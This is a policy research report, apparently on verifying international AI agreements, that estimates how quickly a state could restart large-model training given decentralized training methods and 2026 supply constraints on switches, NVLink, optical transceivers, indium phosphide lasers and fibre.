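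The team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. To keep the accelerators computing 90 percent of the time, ordinary training needed 183 Gb/s and the new method needed 3 Gb/s. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced this to 0.75 Gb/s. In a separate test, the change to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32 percent, so this form of compression has a limit.

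The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the work, reports links of 2 to 5 Gb/s and training more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The technical paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because the team reserved no extra bandwidth for the conventional run. A more telling result is that the scattered groups trained about as fast as groups in one data centre using the same method.

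The largest run of this kind used the ordinary internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who each had at least eight B200 accelerators. The participants exchanged results every 30 steps, compressed more than 146-fold. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the compression method, reports that at most 20 participants took part at a time and that the internet traffic added little to training time. The method sends only the largest changes, in 2 bits each. It probably avoids the trouble DeepMind had at 2 bits because each participant keeps whatever the compression left out and adds it to later exchanges.

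The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the network. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards.

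Waiting longer between exchanges seems to reduce quality somewhat. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, another gauge of prediction error, on a small language model trained with two groups. Perplexity rose from 34.1 with an exchange at every step to 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. With four groups, however, exchanging every 128 steps gave slightly better results than ordinary training. Most such studies compare only prediction error, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that few researchers have checked how the models perform after fine-tuning. The two large projects of 2026 provide some of this missing evidence. DeepMind's team reports no harm to later training stages, and Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chat model that is competitive with similar ones.

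### What this means for a restart

These methods are more useful to a state rebuilding one data centre than one would expect from the internet runs, because even poor equipment inside a hall is much faster than the internet. In the worked example, each group of 1,024 accelerators sends 1.5 terabytes in a full exchange. If the groups spread this over 24 steps, as DeepMind did, each needs about 85 Gb/s of bandwidth to the other groups, or about 21 Gb/s with 4-bit numbers. One 400 Gb/s link per group would be more than enough, and a single switch could connect all 16 groups.

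The state could also start training on the groups it had already connected and add others as switches arrived. DeepMind's team added groups to a running job and later removed them. In one test on a 2-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of groups for part of the run cut training to 75 percent of the original time, with the same total amount of computing and about the same quality. The team also mixed two generations of TPU in one run without losing quality, which would help if the stockpile came from several years of purchases.

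A hastily rebuilt cluster would probably also break down more often. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* warns that standard DiLoCo handles slow or failing groups badly because the others have to wait for them. DeepMind's newer, decoupled version continues without them. In DeepMind's simulation of 150,000 chips that each fail about once a year, ordinary training spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, while the decoupled version spent 98 percent.

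The groups need not be in the same building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to carry out a large run together. A state could then avoid building one conspicuous hall, though each site would still need its own internal network.

The main reason for caution is scale. The 72-billion-parameter run took about 5 × 10²³ operations. The example cluster would perform about sixty times as many, 3 × 10²⁵, in 54 days, which is how long Liao and colleagues say Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. DeepMind's controlled comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters. DeepMind found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which gives some support for extrapolating, but also that results were slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight, at least for a small model. For a breakout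 estimate, it seems reasonable to assume that a state could train in 8 to 20 loosely connected groups with a small loss of quality, and make up for much of that loss by training somewhat longer. Assuming that each of 228 racks could be its own group would go well beyond the evidence.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Copies of a model that only answer requests exchange almost no data with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. A group of 72 accelerators, each generating 10,000 tokens per second, sends and receives about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. In ordinary training with ten-second steps, a group would have to move about 270 gigabytes per second, more than 100,000 times as much.

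Their measurements agree in order of magnitude, though the cluster had only two servers with two A100 accelerators each. Text inference caused about 10 kilobytes per second of traffic between the servers, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and training caused one to three gigabytes per second. Training with DiLoCo and exchanging results only every 500 steps cut the total training traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still came in bursts far above the inference traffic.

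If a model is too large for one accelerator, inference needs fast links between the accelerators that hold each copy. At one byte per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on the eight accelerators of an H100 server, whose NVLink switches are on the board. A state that stored complete servers could therefore run such a model without the data-centre fabric, using only an ordinary network to load the model and carry requests and answers.

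Reinforcement learning lies between the two. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computation is inference, and comparatively little is conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that limits on network traffic may not stop reinforcement learning, but they leave the analysis to later work.

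A rough calculation supports their concern. After each update, the accelerators that generate attempts need a one-way transfer of the new parameters. For a 400-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each copy is 800 gigabytes. An NVL72 rack with a 10 Gb/s link for each accelerator receives a copy in nine seconds, and a rack with a single 10 Gb/s link receives it in eleven minutes. Long attempts can also take many minutes, and the rack can keep working with slightly old parameters during the transfer. Only the accelerators that compute the updates need a fast network among themselves. Engineers can reduce the traffic further with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

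This matters for breakout because an agreement might let states keep their existing models. A state that already has a strong pretrained model could improve it with reinforcement learning on a much poorer network than it would need to pretrain a new model. How far it could get without further pretraining is uncertain. A breakout estimate that considers only pretraining could overstate the delay caused by missing switches.

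### Which missing parts stop the work

For the 400-billion-parameter example, the effects are roughly these:

| Missing equipment | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up links in the server or rack | Steps take about 60% longer on a full scale-out network; impractical on a slow one | Slows both generation and updates | Slows any model too large for one accelerator |
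| Switches and links among the servers of a group | Stops it, unless each rack can hold the model | Stops the updates, with the same exception | Hardly matters if the model fits in a server or rack |
| Most of the capacity between groups | Up to 20% longer at 10 Gb/s per accelerator; hardly matters with infrequent exchange | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| Every link between groups | Confines the run to one group, at a sixteenth of the speed | Confines the updates to one group | Hardly matters |

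If a state had no connection between groups, a 54-day run would take more than two years on one group of 1,024. But almost any government could presumably find a few hundred ordinary network links, so the last row is mostly theoretical.

A state cannot easily do without the network inside each group, and the number of switches it needs depends on how small the groups can be. Sixteen groups of 1,024 accelerators need 768 switches with 64 ports, compared with 1,280 for the full three-tier network. Thirty-two groups of 512 need only 256, because eight switches, one for each accelerator position in a server, can join a group's 64 servers without a second tier. The groups could exchange results over the servers' ordinary Ethernet ports. At 10 Gb/s per server, an exchange takes about 19 seconds, and the groups would have 24 steps, or 141 seconds, to complete it.

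The 256-switch design works in theory, but it has 32 groups, and the largest published run had only about 20. The 768-switch design stays within that range. For a state willing to accept some risk and a somewhat slower run, the delay therefore depends on how quickly it can obtain several hundred switches, not the full 1,280.

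## Who makes the switches and chip-to-chip links, and how long do they take to deliver?

A state that needs a few hundred switches can buy Ethernet models from several companies. Most of those companies get the main chip from Broadcom, an American designer, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the fastest switch chips. Only Nvidia sells InfiniBand and NVLink switches. A new customer in late 2026 would probably wait about a year for a large order of AI cluster switches, although this is an inference from figures on parts and ordinary business equipment.

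### The switch chip

The main component of a switch is the chip that forwards data. A switch with 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second needs a chip that can forward 25.6 terabits per second. Broadcom first shipped one in 2019, so such chips are no longer the most advanced. Dell'Oro Group (2026), a market research firm, found that 800-gigabit models made up the vast majority of Ethernet switches sold for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026.

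An 800-gigabit port can usually carry two 400-gigabit links, so a 64-port switch of the newer kind can carry 128 of them. In the earlier design with 16 groups of 1,024 accelerators, one such switch for each of the eight accelerator positions in a server can connect all 128 servers in a group. The cluster then needs 128 switches, eight per group, instead of 768 of the older kind.

Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell are the main designers of switch chips outside China. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to AI hardware, puts Broadcom's share of Ethernet switches in cloud data centres at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the segment. This estimate is loose, but other evidence also suggests a large share. Arista (2026), one of the largest American switch makers, told investors in August that it relies mainly on Broadcom for its switch chips. According to *Data center networking in 2026*, a blog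 post by the vendor Lean SupplAI, most switch brands other than Nvidia ship models with Broadcom's Tomahawk chips.

TSMC makes the high-end switch chips of all four designers. Cisco designs its own Silicon One chips but depends on TSMC to manufacture them (Network World, 2026). An advanced wafer takes roughly three to four months to go through a factory, even without a queue. The chips then go to a packaging plant, which mounts each one on a base that connects its thousands of contacts to a circuit board.

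CNAS found that switch chips compete with accelerators for wafers, but a restart needs very few wafers for its switches. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size. If only a third of them worked, 768 switches with one chip each would need about 40 wafers, a tiny order for a factory that processes thousands every month. The obstacle is getting a place in TSMC's schedule, which might be easier for a government than for a small company.

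### Memory, circuit boards and assembly

Every switch also contains a small ordinary computer that runs its software and needs memory, called DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. The article also cites an estimate that contract prices rose 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Switches need less memory than servers do, but Gartner, a research firm that Network World consulted, expects memory to make up as much as 25 percent of the cost of network hardware by the end of 2027.

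The amount of memory is small too. If each of 768 switches has 32 gigabytes, the total is about 25 terabytes, roughly what a dozen H100 servers contain. A state may not be able to move modules from one machine to another, because they may not be interchangeable. The memory shortage affects switch makers mainly because larger customers have reserved the supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts.

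Circuit boards have become a second cause of delay. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* quotes a Broadcom director who said in April 2026 that the wait for boards had grown from six weeks to six months. It also mentions waits of up to 30 months for some orders, a figure from one unnamed supplier. Boards for AI servers have three to five times as many layers as conventional ones, so they use more material and factory time. Fast switches also need boards with many layers and special low-loss materials, and these presumably compete for the same production lines. By July, *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) was reporting longer waits for memory, boards and passive components, the small parts such as capacitors that every board needs.

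Contract manufacturers assemble the parts. Arista's switches come mainly from factories in Malaysia, Vietnam and Mexico, so the US government would need other countries' help to get more of them quickly. Arista generally has no guaranteed supply contracts with its component suppliers, and warns that it might have to redesign a product if it could not get a part. A buyer can avoid that redesign by choosing a brand that uses a different chip, but ZeroUno's *Shortage infrastrutture IT* (2026) argues that changing brands helps less than it did in past shortages because many makers now depend on the same suppliers.

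### Who sells the finished switches

Ethernet has overtaken InfiniBand in AI clusters. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) puts Ethernet at more than two thirds of spending on switches for AI clusters in 2025. Nvidia and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer that builds switches for cloud companies, together made nearly half of the Ethernet sales. If they split that half evenly, Nvidia had about a quarter of the Ethernet market plus the InfiniBand market, or up to half of all switch sales for AI clusters.

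In the second quarter of 2026, Celestica was still first in Ethernet switches for AI clusters, closely followed by Nvidia, then Arista and Cisco. Cisco gained the most share. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* puts Cisco's AI orders from the largest cloud companies at $9.3 billion for the fiscal year. The ranking changes when all data-centre switches are counted. IEEE ComSoc (2026), a blog of the engineering society's communications branch, reports that Nvidia passed both Arista and Cisco in data-centre Ethernet revenue in 2025, largely by selling switches together with its accelerators. An Arista executive still claimed first place for Arista in 2026.

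A restart is a small order compared with these sales. Feng and colleagues assume a price of $40,000 per switch, so 768 switches would cost about $31 million. That is less than one percent of the $3.66 billion that Arista took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to aktiencheck.de's *Arista Networks Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German account of its results. A government with influence over one large maker would only have to divert a few days of that maker's output, while other governments would have to join the queue or buy through intermediaries.

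### Which accelerators need one maker's links?

IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric* describes both InfiniBand and NVLink as single-vendor networks, but a state could replace InfiniBand far more easily than NVLink. The ConnectX-7 network cards in a standard H100 server can run either InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a state that had lost its InfiniBand switches could buy Ethernet ones, change the cards' settings and replace any optical modules that work only with InfiniBand. Its engineers would also have to tune the network so that bursts of training traffic did not cause packet loss or delays. Meta has shown that Ethernet works at this scale by training its largest Llama 3 model over it on about 16,000 H100s.

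NVLink ports work only with other NVLink ports, so no Ethernet switch can take the place of a missing NVLink tray. Other accelerators also have their own links inside the server or rack, but nearly all of them use Ethernet beyond it:

| Accelerator | Links in the server or rack | Links beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, eight per server | NVLink, with switches on the board | InfiniBand or Ethernet |
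| Nvidia NVL72 | NVLink, with switches in separate trays | InfiniBand or Ethernet |
| AMD MI300X, eight per server | AMD's own links, wired directly between chips | InfiniBand or Ethernet |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Ethernet | Ethernet |
| Google TPU | Google's own links, which also run between racks | Ethernet, between TPU systems |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei's Unified Bus, across several racks | Ethernet |

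NVL72 racks, TPU systems and CloudMatrix 384 depend most on a single maker, because their internal switches or cables can be removed and only one designer can supply replacements for each system.

Other companies are trying to bring Ethernet inside the rack. Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra chip, designed for this purpose, forwards a packet in about 250 nanoseconds, although IEEE ComSoc cautions that this speed alone does not show that the chip matches NVLink in training. The switches will also take time to arrive in quantity. Arista said at its November 2026 results that it expects significant revenue from them only from 2028. They will be useful for new accelerators with Ethernet ports, but they cannot restore an NVL72 rack already in storage.

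Waiting times for NVLink trays probably follow those for whole racks. Nvidia prefers to sell accelerators, switches, optics and cables together, as Fierce Network's *'AI tailwind' keeps Arista at No. 1 spot in data center switching* (2026) notes. A state that had only compute trays and could not get spare switch trays might have to take them from other racks.

### Network cards and copper cables

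Network cards are easier to replace. Nvidia dominates the market for the cards in its own servers, but Broadcom and AMD also sell 400-gigabit Ethernet cards that fit a standard server slot. A state that kept its servers would normally have the cards too. The cards in an NVL72's compute trays are harder to replace, because they sit in mountings that Nvidia designed for the tray, and an ordinary card may not fit.

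Copper cables need no advanced chips, except for some longer types that contain small amplifiers. Amphenol, Molex and TE Connectivity are the best-known makers of high-speed cables and connectors, and Luxshare is a large Chinese one. The cables between servers and switches follow common standards, so a buyer can mix suppliers. The cable cartridges in an NVL72 rack fit only that design, and Amphenol is reportedly the main supplier. A competent connector company could copy them, but it would need detailed drawings and new tooling, and getting those could take months.

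Copper will probably stay in use for short links. Arista's chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, expects most customers to keep using copper and plug-in optical modules through 2028 or 2029 (Network World, *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*, 2026). So there should still be factories able to make copper cables if a state breaks an agreement in the next few years.

### Waiting times in 2026

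The longest published waits are for business IT equipment in general. An analyst told Network World that companies that used to wait 30 to 45 days now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. He was describing infrastructure that included servers and storage, at companies with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 servers. Servers may take longer to arrive than switches because they need much more memory. ZeroUno describes waits that can exceed six months, with pressure spreading from memory to servers, storage and network equipment.

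Some figures cover only networking equipment, though not the switches inside AI clusters. RETN, a British network operator, reports waits of 12 to 15 months for optical-network equipment that used to take three, according to Computertrends' *AI boom už zdražuje i síťovou infrastrukturu* (2026). These delays matter mostly for connecting distant sites. IT-Online's *Higher campus switch prices drive record revenue* (2026) reports that prices of office switches rose by 18 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and that some makers could not fill all their orders. Office switches are too slow for the network inside a group, but a state might use the better ones to connect groups to each other.

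The most relevant evidence comes from Arista, which sells switches for AI clusters. When it reported results in late 2025, the company said components took 38 to 52 weeks to arrive, according to Converge Digest. In 2026 it warned of wafer shortages, suppliers withdrawing promised deliveries, and lead times beyond 52 weeks, probably also for components.

A customer may wait less time for a switch than Arista waits for its parts, because Arista orders ahead. At the end of June 2026, it had $9.7 billion of purchase commitments, nearly all for delivery within a year. If the parts are already in a warehouse, assembly and testing should take weeks. But Arista orders parts for the customers it expects, mostly large cloud companies with long-standing forecasts. A new customer with a large order might have to wait for more parts to arrive, and then for assembly. A wait of two to four months seems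 plausible if a maker diverts stock to the buyer, and 12 to 15 months if it has to order everything.

By August 2026, Arista's supply had begun to improve. The company had secured its memory for the year and found additional suppliers for some parts, and it could add capacity for circuit boards and optics within 12 months. Its revenue was 20.5 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. Higher prices or earlier deliveries may explain part of the increase, but supply probably grew too. Ullal still doesn't expect the industry-wide shortage to end until 2028, and Dell'Oro Group expects supply to limit sales of AI cluster switches for at least another one to two years.

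All these waits come from a period of extraordinary demand, much of which would disappear if AI development halted. They are better evidence of how long the queue is in 2026 than of how long a switch takes to make.

### China's switches and links

Chinese companies can supply Ethernet switches, but the leading Chinese AI clusters have often used foreign switches. DeepSeek connected the accelerators for its V3 model with Nvidia's InfiniBand. Alibaba's network of about 15,000 accelerators uses switches with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, equivalent to 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip has the same capacity, so Alibaba probably used Broadcom chips.

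Huawei, ZTE and Centec all design switch chips in China. Centec has announced one that handles 25.6 terabits per second, enough for the 64-port switches in the standard H100 design. The announcement is weak evidence of how many chips the company can deliver or how well they handle training traffic. But manufacturing them in China looks feasible. Broadcom's first chip of this capacity used a 7-nanometre process, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made chips of roughly that class for Huawei's phones since 2023. Even with a poor yield, several hundred switches would need only a few dozen wafers.

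Independent evidence on sales is mixed. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026) reports that Dell'Oro expects Huawei and H3C, another Chinese switch maker, to be among the companies that benefit most from growth in front-end networks, the ordinary networks that connect servers to users and storage. But none of the four leading sellers of Ethernet switches for AI clusters is Chinese. That ranking probably understates Huawei's output, because Huawei's Unified Bus is not Ethernet and the company sells its switches as part of complete systems.

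The performance claims for Unified Bus need more caution. The small performance loss reported for UB-Mesh comes from Huawei's own engineers, who had an incentive to choose favourable tests. DeepSeek's engineers mention Unified Bus but did not measure it. Huawei has sold CloudMatrix 384 to customers, which is stronger evidence that the links work, but they could still be slower or less reliable than Huawei claims.

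The switches China would need for a restart therefore depend on which systems it had stored. Nvidia servers could use Chinese Ethernet switches, with some loss of speed if the domestic switch chips are slower. CloudMatrix systems that had lost their internal switches would need new ones from Huawei. Foreign export controls could not directly block that supply, so an agreement that relied on a shortage of these switches would have to include inspections at Huawei and its chip manufacturer.

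## Why are optical transceivers and fibre in short supply?

Switches more than a few metres apart need transceivers and fibre between them, and in late 2026 transceivers may well be harder to buy than the switches. Most of the longer links use indium phosphide (InP) lasers, and factories can't make enough of them to meet demand. The leading maker says it has sold its output through early 2029. Fibre is also scarce, but less so. A restart could avoid part of the laser shortage, because links of up to about 50 metres can use a different kind of laser.

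### Inside a transceiver

A signal leaving a switch chip crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of copper before it reaches the transceiver, and at these speeds it arrives distorted. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the transceiver corrects the distortion. A modulator then uses the signal to vary the brightness of a laser beam. Each pulse of light has one of four brightness levels, so it carries two bits. A channel of 100 gigabits per second, called a lane, therefore sends about 50 billion pulses per second. At the other end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light back into an electric current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP recovers the bits. A 400-gigabit link in an H100 cluster usually has four lanes in each direction.

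Silicon can guide, split and modulate light, but it is very poor at producing it. As Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* explains, an electron that drops to a lower energy level in InP releases its energy efficiently as light, whereas in silicon most of the energy becomes heat. The size of the drop, called the bandgap, sets the wavelength:

wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1,240 / bandgap in electronvolts

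Pure InP has a bandgap of 1.34 electronvolts and would emit light at about 925 nanometres. Data-centre links commonly work at 1,310 nanometres, which suits glass fibre better and requires a bandgap of about 0.95 electronvolts. Manufacturers therefore coat an InP wafer with thin crystal layers of related compounds, which contain elements such as gallium and arsenic. The atoms in these layers have the same spacing as those in the wafer, so the crystal has few defects.

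Transceivers modulate light in two main ways. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines the laser and the modulator on one InP chip. EMLs send a clean signal over long distances, but TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) describes them as very hard to produce, with only a few suppliers. In the other design, silicon photonics, an InP laser shines steadily and a separate silicon chip modulates its light. This continuous-wave (CW) laser is simpler, so more companies can make it, and one laser can often feed two or four lanes.

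Cloud companies that could not get EMLs have turned to silicon photonics, which uses CW lasers instead. But TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, warned in December 2025 that CW lasers were also running short. Laser makers wait a long time for production equipment, and they have to cut the laser chips apart and run them for long periods to find those that fail early.

The shortest links need neither design, because they can use VCSELs, small lasers made from gallium arsenide instead of InP. VCSEL modules reach roughly 50 to 100 metres at 100 gigabits per lane, and Nvidia sells them for H100 clusters. A group of 1,024 accelerators fits in 32 racks at four servers per rack, so most or all of its links could be short enough. A state that rebuilt its network in groups of this size might therefore need few InP lasers. TrendForce's warning covers EMLs and CW lasers but not VCSELs, though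 VCSEL modules still contain DSPs and circuit boards and come from many of the same companies.

### How many lasers a cluster needs

The standard network for 16,384 accelerators has 49,152 links. If every link used EMLs, with four lanes in each direction, the state would need:

49,152 × 8 = 393,216 lasers

Silicon photonics would reduce this to between about 98,000 and 197,000, depending on how many lanes share a laser.

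The 57,344 modules in the standard design are a small number for the industry. TrendForce expected manufacturers to ship nearly 63 million transceivers with speeds of 800 gigabits per second or more in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. At the 2026 rate, they would make 57,344 in about eight hours. Vallo, in *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, forecasts about 150 million shipments for 2026 and 2027. If that is the total for both years, the two forecasts agree well.

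TrendForce's forecast of sales is harder to reconcile with its forecast of shipments. Compound Semiconductor's *AI optical transceiver market to reach $26b in 2026* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects sales of transceivers for AI to grow from $16.5 billion in 2025 to $26 billion in 2026. Dividing sales by shipments gives about $690 per module in 2025 and $410 in 2026. A 40 percent fall in price during a shortage is hard to believe, so the forecasts probably cover different products. But even if actual shipments were half as large, the cluster's modules would equal less than a day's shipments.

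### From indium to wafers

Each stage of the supply chain depends on a few companies or one country:

| Stage | Main producers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Refined indium | Zinc refiners | China produces about 70% |
| InP wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX Advanced Metals | The first two make almost 80%, JX about 10% |
| InP laser chips | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo Electric, Broadcom | Lumentum leads, especially in EMLs |
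| DSPs | Marvell, Broadcom | Both are American |
| Finished modules | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | The two largest are Chinese |

Indium is a by-product of zinc refining, so a higher indium price does not raise output much unless refiners also process more zinc ore. The Next Web (2026) cites the US Geological Survey, which has no commercial interest in indium, for China's 70 percent share. Cefai notes in *China tightens indium export checks as AI demand increases* that most of the metal goes into displays and solder.

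A restart would need very little indium. A laser chip is much smaller than a square millimetre, so a three-inch wafer holds thousands. If each wafer gave 5,000 working lasers, the 393,216 EMLs would take about 80 wafers. Each wafer contains roughly ten grams of indium, so all 80 would contain less than a kilogram. Wafer makers lose more indium in cutting and polishing, but one person could still carry the total amount needed.

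The wafers are harder to replace. To make them, a manufacturer combines pure indium and phosphorus, grows the material into a single crystal and slices it. Large crystals with few defects are difficult to grow, and a new supplier has to show laser makers that its wafers are good enough. AXT, an American company, makes its wafers in China and needs a Chinese government permit to export them.

China put InP on its export control list in February 2025. AXT received its first export permits in late June, and its InP revenue for that quarter was only $3.6 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. Exports then recovered unevenly. AXT's revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was $23 million, below its forecast of $27 million to $30 million. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits*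 (2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to China issuing fewer permits than AXT had expected.

The controls worried American buyers enough that they went to their government. In early May 2026, Coherent warned investors of an InP shortage. About a week later its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation on President Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the permit delays, according to *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*.

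North America accounted for 1 percent of AXT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 6 percent a year earlier. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) links the drop to export permits. The North American share understates how much American companies depend on AXT. Lumentum, for example, makes many of its lasers in Japan, so wafers shipped there probably count as sales to Asia.

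AXT has expanded surprisingly fast for a maker of such a difficult material. It doubled its InP capacity between the start of 2026 and August, and plans to double it again in 2027. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports InP revenue of $54.3 million for the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Higher prices explain some of the increase. But demand grew even faster, and the company's order backlog rose from just over $100 million to more than $500 million in three months. AXT says it is rationing supply to all its customers.

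Chinese laser makers are rationed too, but AXT can ship to them without a permit. By the second quarter, China already accounted for more than half of AXT's revenue.

### The shortage of lasers

Vallo, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, argues that the scarcest thing is the capacity to turn raw InP wafers into lasers that work at 200 gigabits per lane and that large cloud companies trust. He therefore considers "InP shortage" a misleading name for the problem, although the supply of raw wafers also matters. A factory has to grow the thin layers, make the chips, package them and test them for long-term reliability. Laser makers already send some of the layer-growing work to specialist companies to save their own capacity.

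His account suggests that a state with older accelerators might find suitable parts more easily, because H100 network cards need only 100 gigabits per lane. To save time, the state could also accept lasers with less testing and replace more of them when they failed. But older types of laser use the same wafers and much of the same factory equipment, so makers may have cut their output to produce more of the newer ones.

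Most of the dated evidence is about Lumentum. *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026), from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, puts 2025 demand for Lumentum's lasers at roughly 30 percent more than it could make. In March 2026, the company was sold out through the end of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum CEO* (2026). In October, its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told Bloomberg that its optoelectronic products were completely sold out through early 2029, as Asianet Newsable reports.

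Hurlston expected Lumentum to fall 30 percent short of demand for some products through 2028. 聯合新聞網's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初*, a Taiwanese account of the same interview, reports that the company will still be unable to meet about 70 percent of demand for some other products at the end of 2027.

All of these October figures come from Lumentum, which benefits when customers and investors believe that its products are scarce. Customers in a shortage also tend to order the same part from several makers, which inflates apparent demand. Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech* quotes a manager at a transceiver supplier whose client forecast its orders through 2028. Meeting that forecast would take about 20 new production lines, and the supplier has three. But the client may buy less than it forecast.

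Advance payments are better evidence, because companies are unlikely to spend large sums to secure parts they could easily buy later. On 2 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced plans to invest $2 billion in Lumentum and buy several billion dollars' worth of its products, in return for rights to future laser capacity. The same day, NVIDIA (2026) announced a $2 billion investment in Coherent, with a similar purchase commitment and rights to both lasers and optical networking products. Neither agreement is exclusive, and neither announcement states how much output NVIDIA can claim. Lumentum has also paid AXT $43.5 million in advance to reserve wafers under a contract running to the end of 2031.

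Nvidia had already reserved a large share of EML capacity before these deals. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that this had pushed waiting times for EMLs beyond 2027 for companies that had not booked early. A state placing an ordinary order would probably be in the same position.

Hurlston said in October that new capacity takes three to five years. He seems to mean building a new factory, because Lumentum has expanded much faster at existing sites. In two years it increased capacity at its main plant in the Tokyo area twelvefold. In April he said that converting existing electronics plants takes half as long as building new ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *光通訊大咖報喜 Lumentum稱雲端業者需求大增 類股滿堂彩*. A single training cluster would need only a few hours' worth of the industry's output, which wouldn't require a new factory, but a maker would have to supply it from output that already belongs to other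 buyers.

### Modules and their other parts

Finished modules come largely from China. Vallo ranks Innolight first by revenue from data-centre modules in 2025, followed by Eoptolink and Coherent. Innolight is a major supplier to Google, and Eoptolink supplies Nvidia and Amazon. The United States was reportedly considering a ban on new Chinese transceiver models in late 2026. The research firm Counterpoint believes that Lumentum and Coherent could not fill the gap if Innolight and other Chinese makers left the market.

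Chinese module makers depend in turn on American designers for their most advanced DSPs. Some short links can use modules without a DSP. In *linear pluggable optics*, the switch chip does the signal processing, which saves power but requires a close match between module and switch. That match may be difficult to achieve with a mixture of old equipment from storage and whatever new parts a state can find.

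Modules also need small circuit boards with very fine copper lines, which Nikkei Asia reports have been short for several quarters. Vallo also points to connectors, lenses and fibre arrays, which have to meet tighter tolerances as speeds rise. These parts get less attention than lasers, and there are few public figures on their lead times. There is also no good public figure for how long a complete order of modules for a cluster takes to arrive. "Sold out through early 2029" describes one company's lasers and is not a delivery date for every transceiver.

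Two newer technologies reduce the number of plug-in modules, but a state using them would still depend on the laser makers. One, *co-packaged optics*, moves the optical parts next to the switch chip so the signal travels through less copper. Most such designs still use external InP lasers. Lumentum describes these lasers as separate units, which keeps them away from the hottest part of the switch and lets technicians replace them. The optical parts beside the chip are harder to repair, and one module maker told Nikkei Asia that a fault there cannot feasibly be fixed. Yole Group expects co-packaged optics to have little effect on sales of plug-in modules for about three years.

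*Optical circuit switches*, like those in Google's TPU systems, also reduce the number of transceivers needed. Lumentum makes these switches as well, and in March 2026 its backlog for them exceeded $400 million.

### Fibre

Fibre makers heat a thick glass rod, called a preform, and draw it into a strand about as thin as a hair. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*, new preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months to build. Large buyers were waiting about 20 weeks for fibre in 2026, and small buyers up to a year. Two large Chinese makers, Hengtong and FiberHome, had orders into early 2027.

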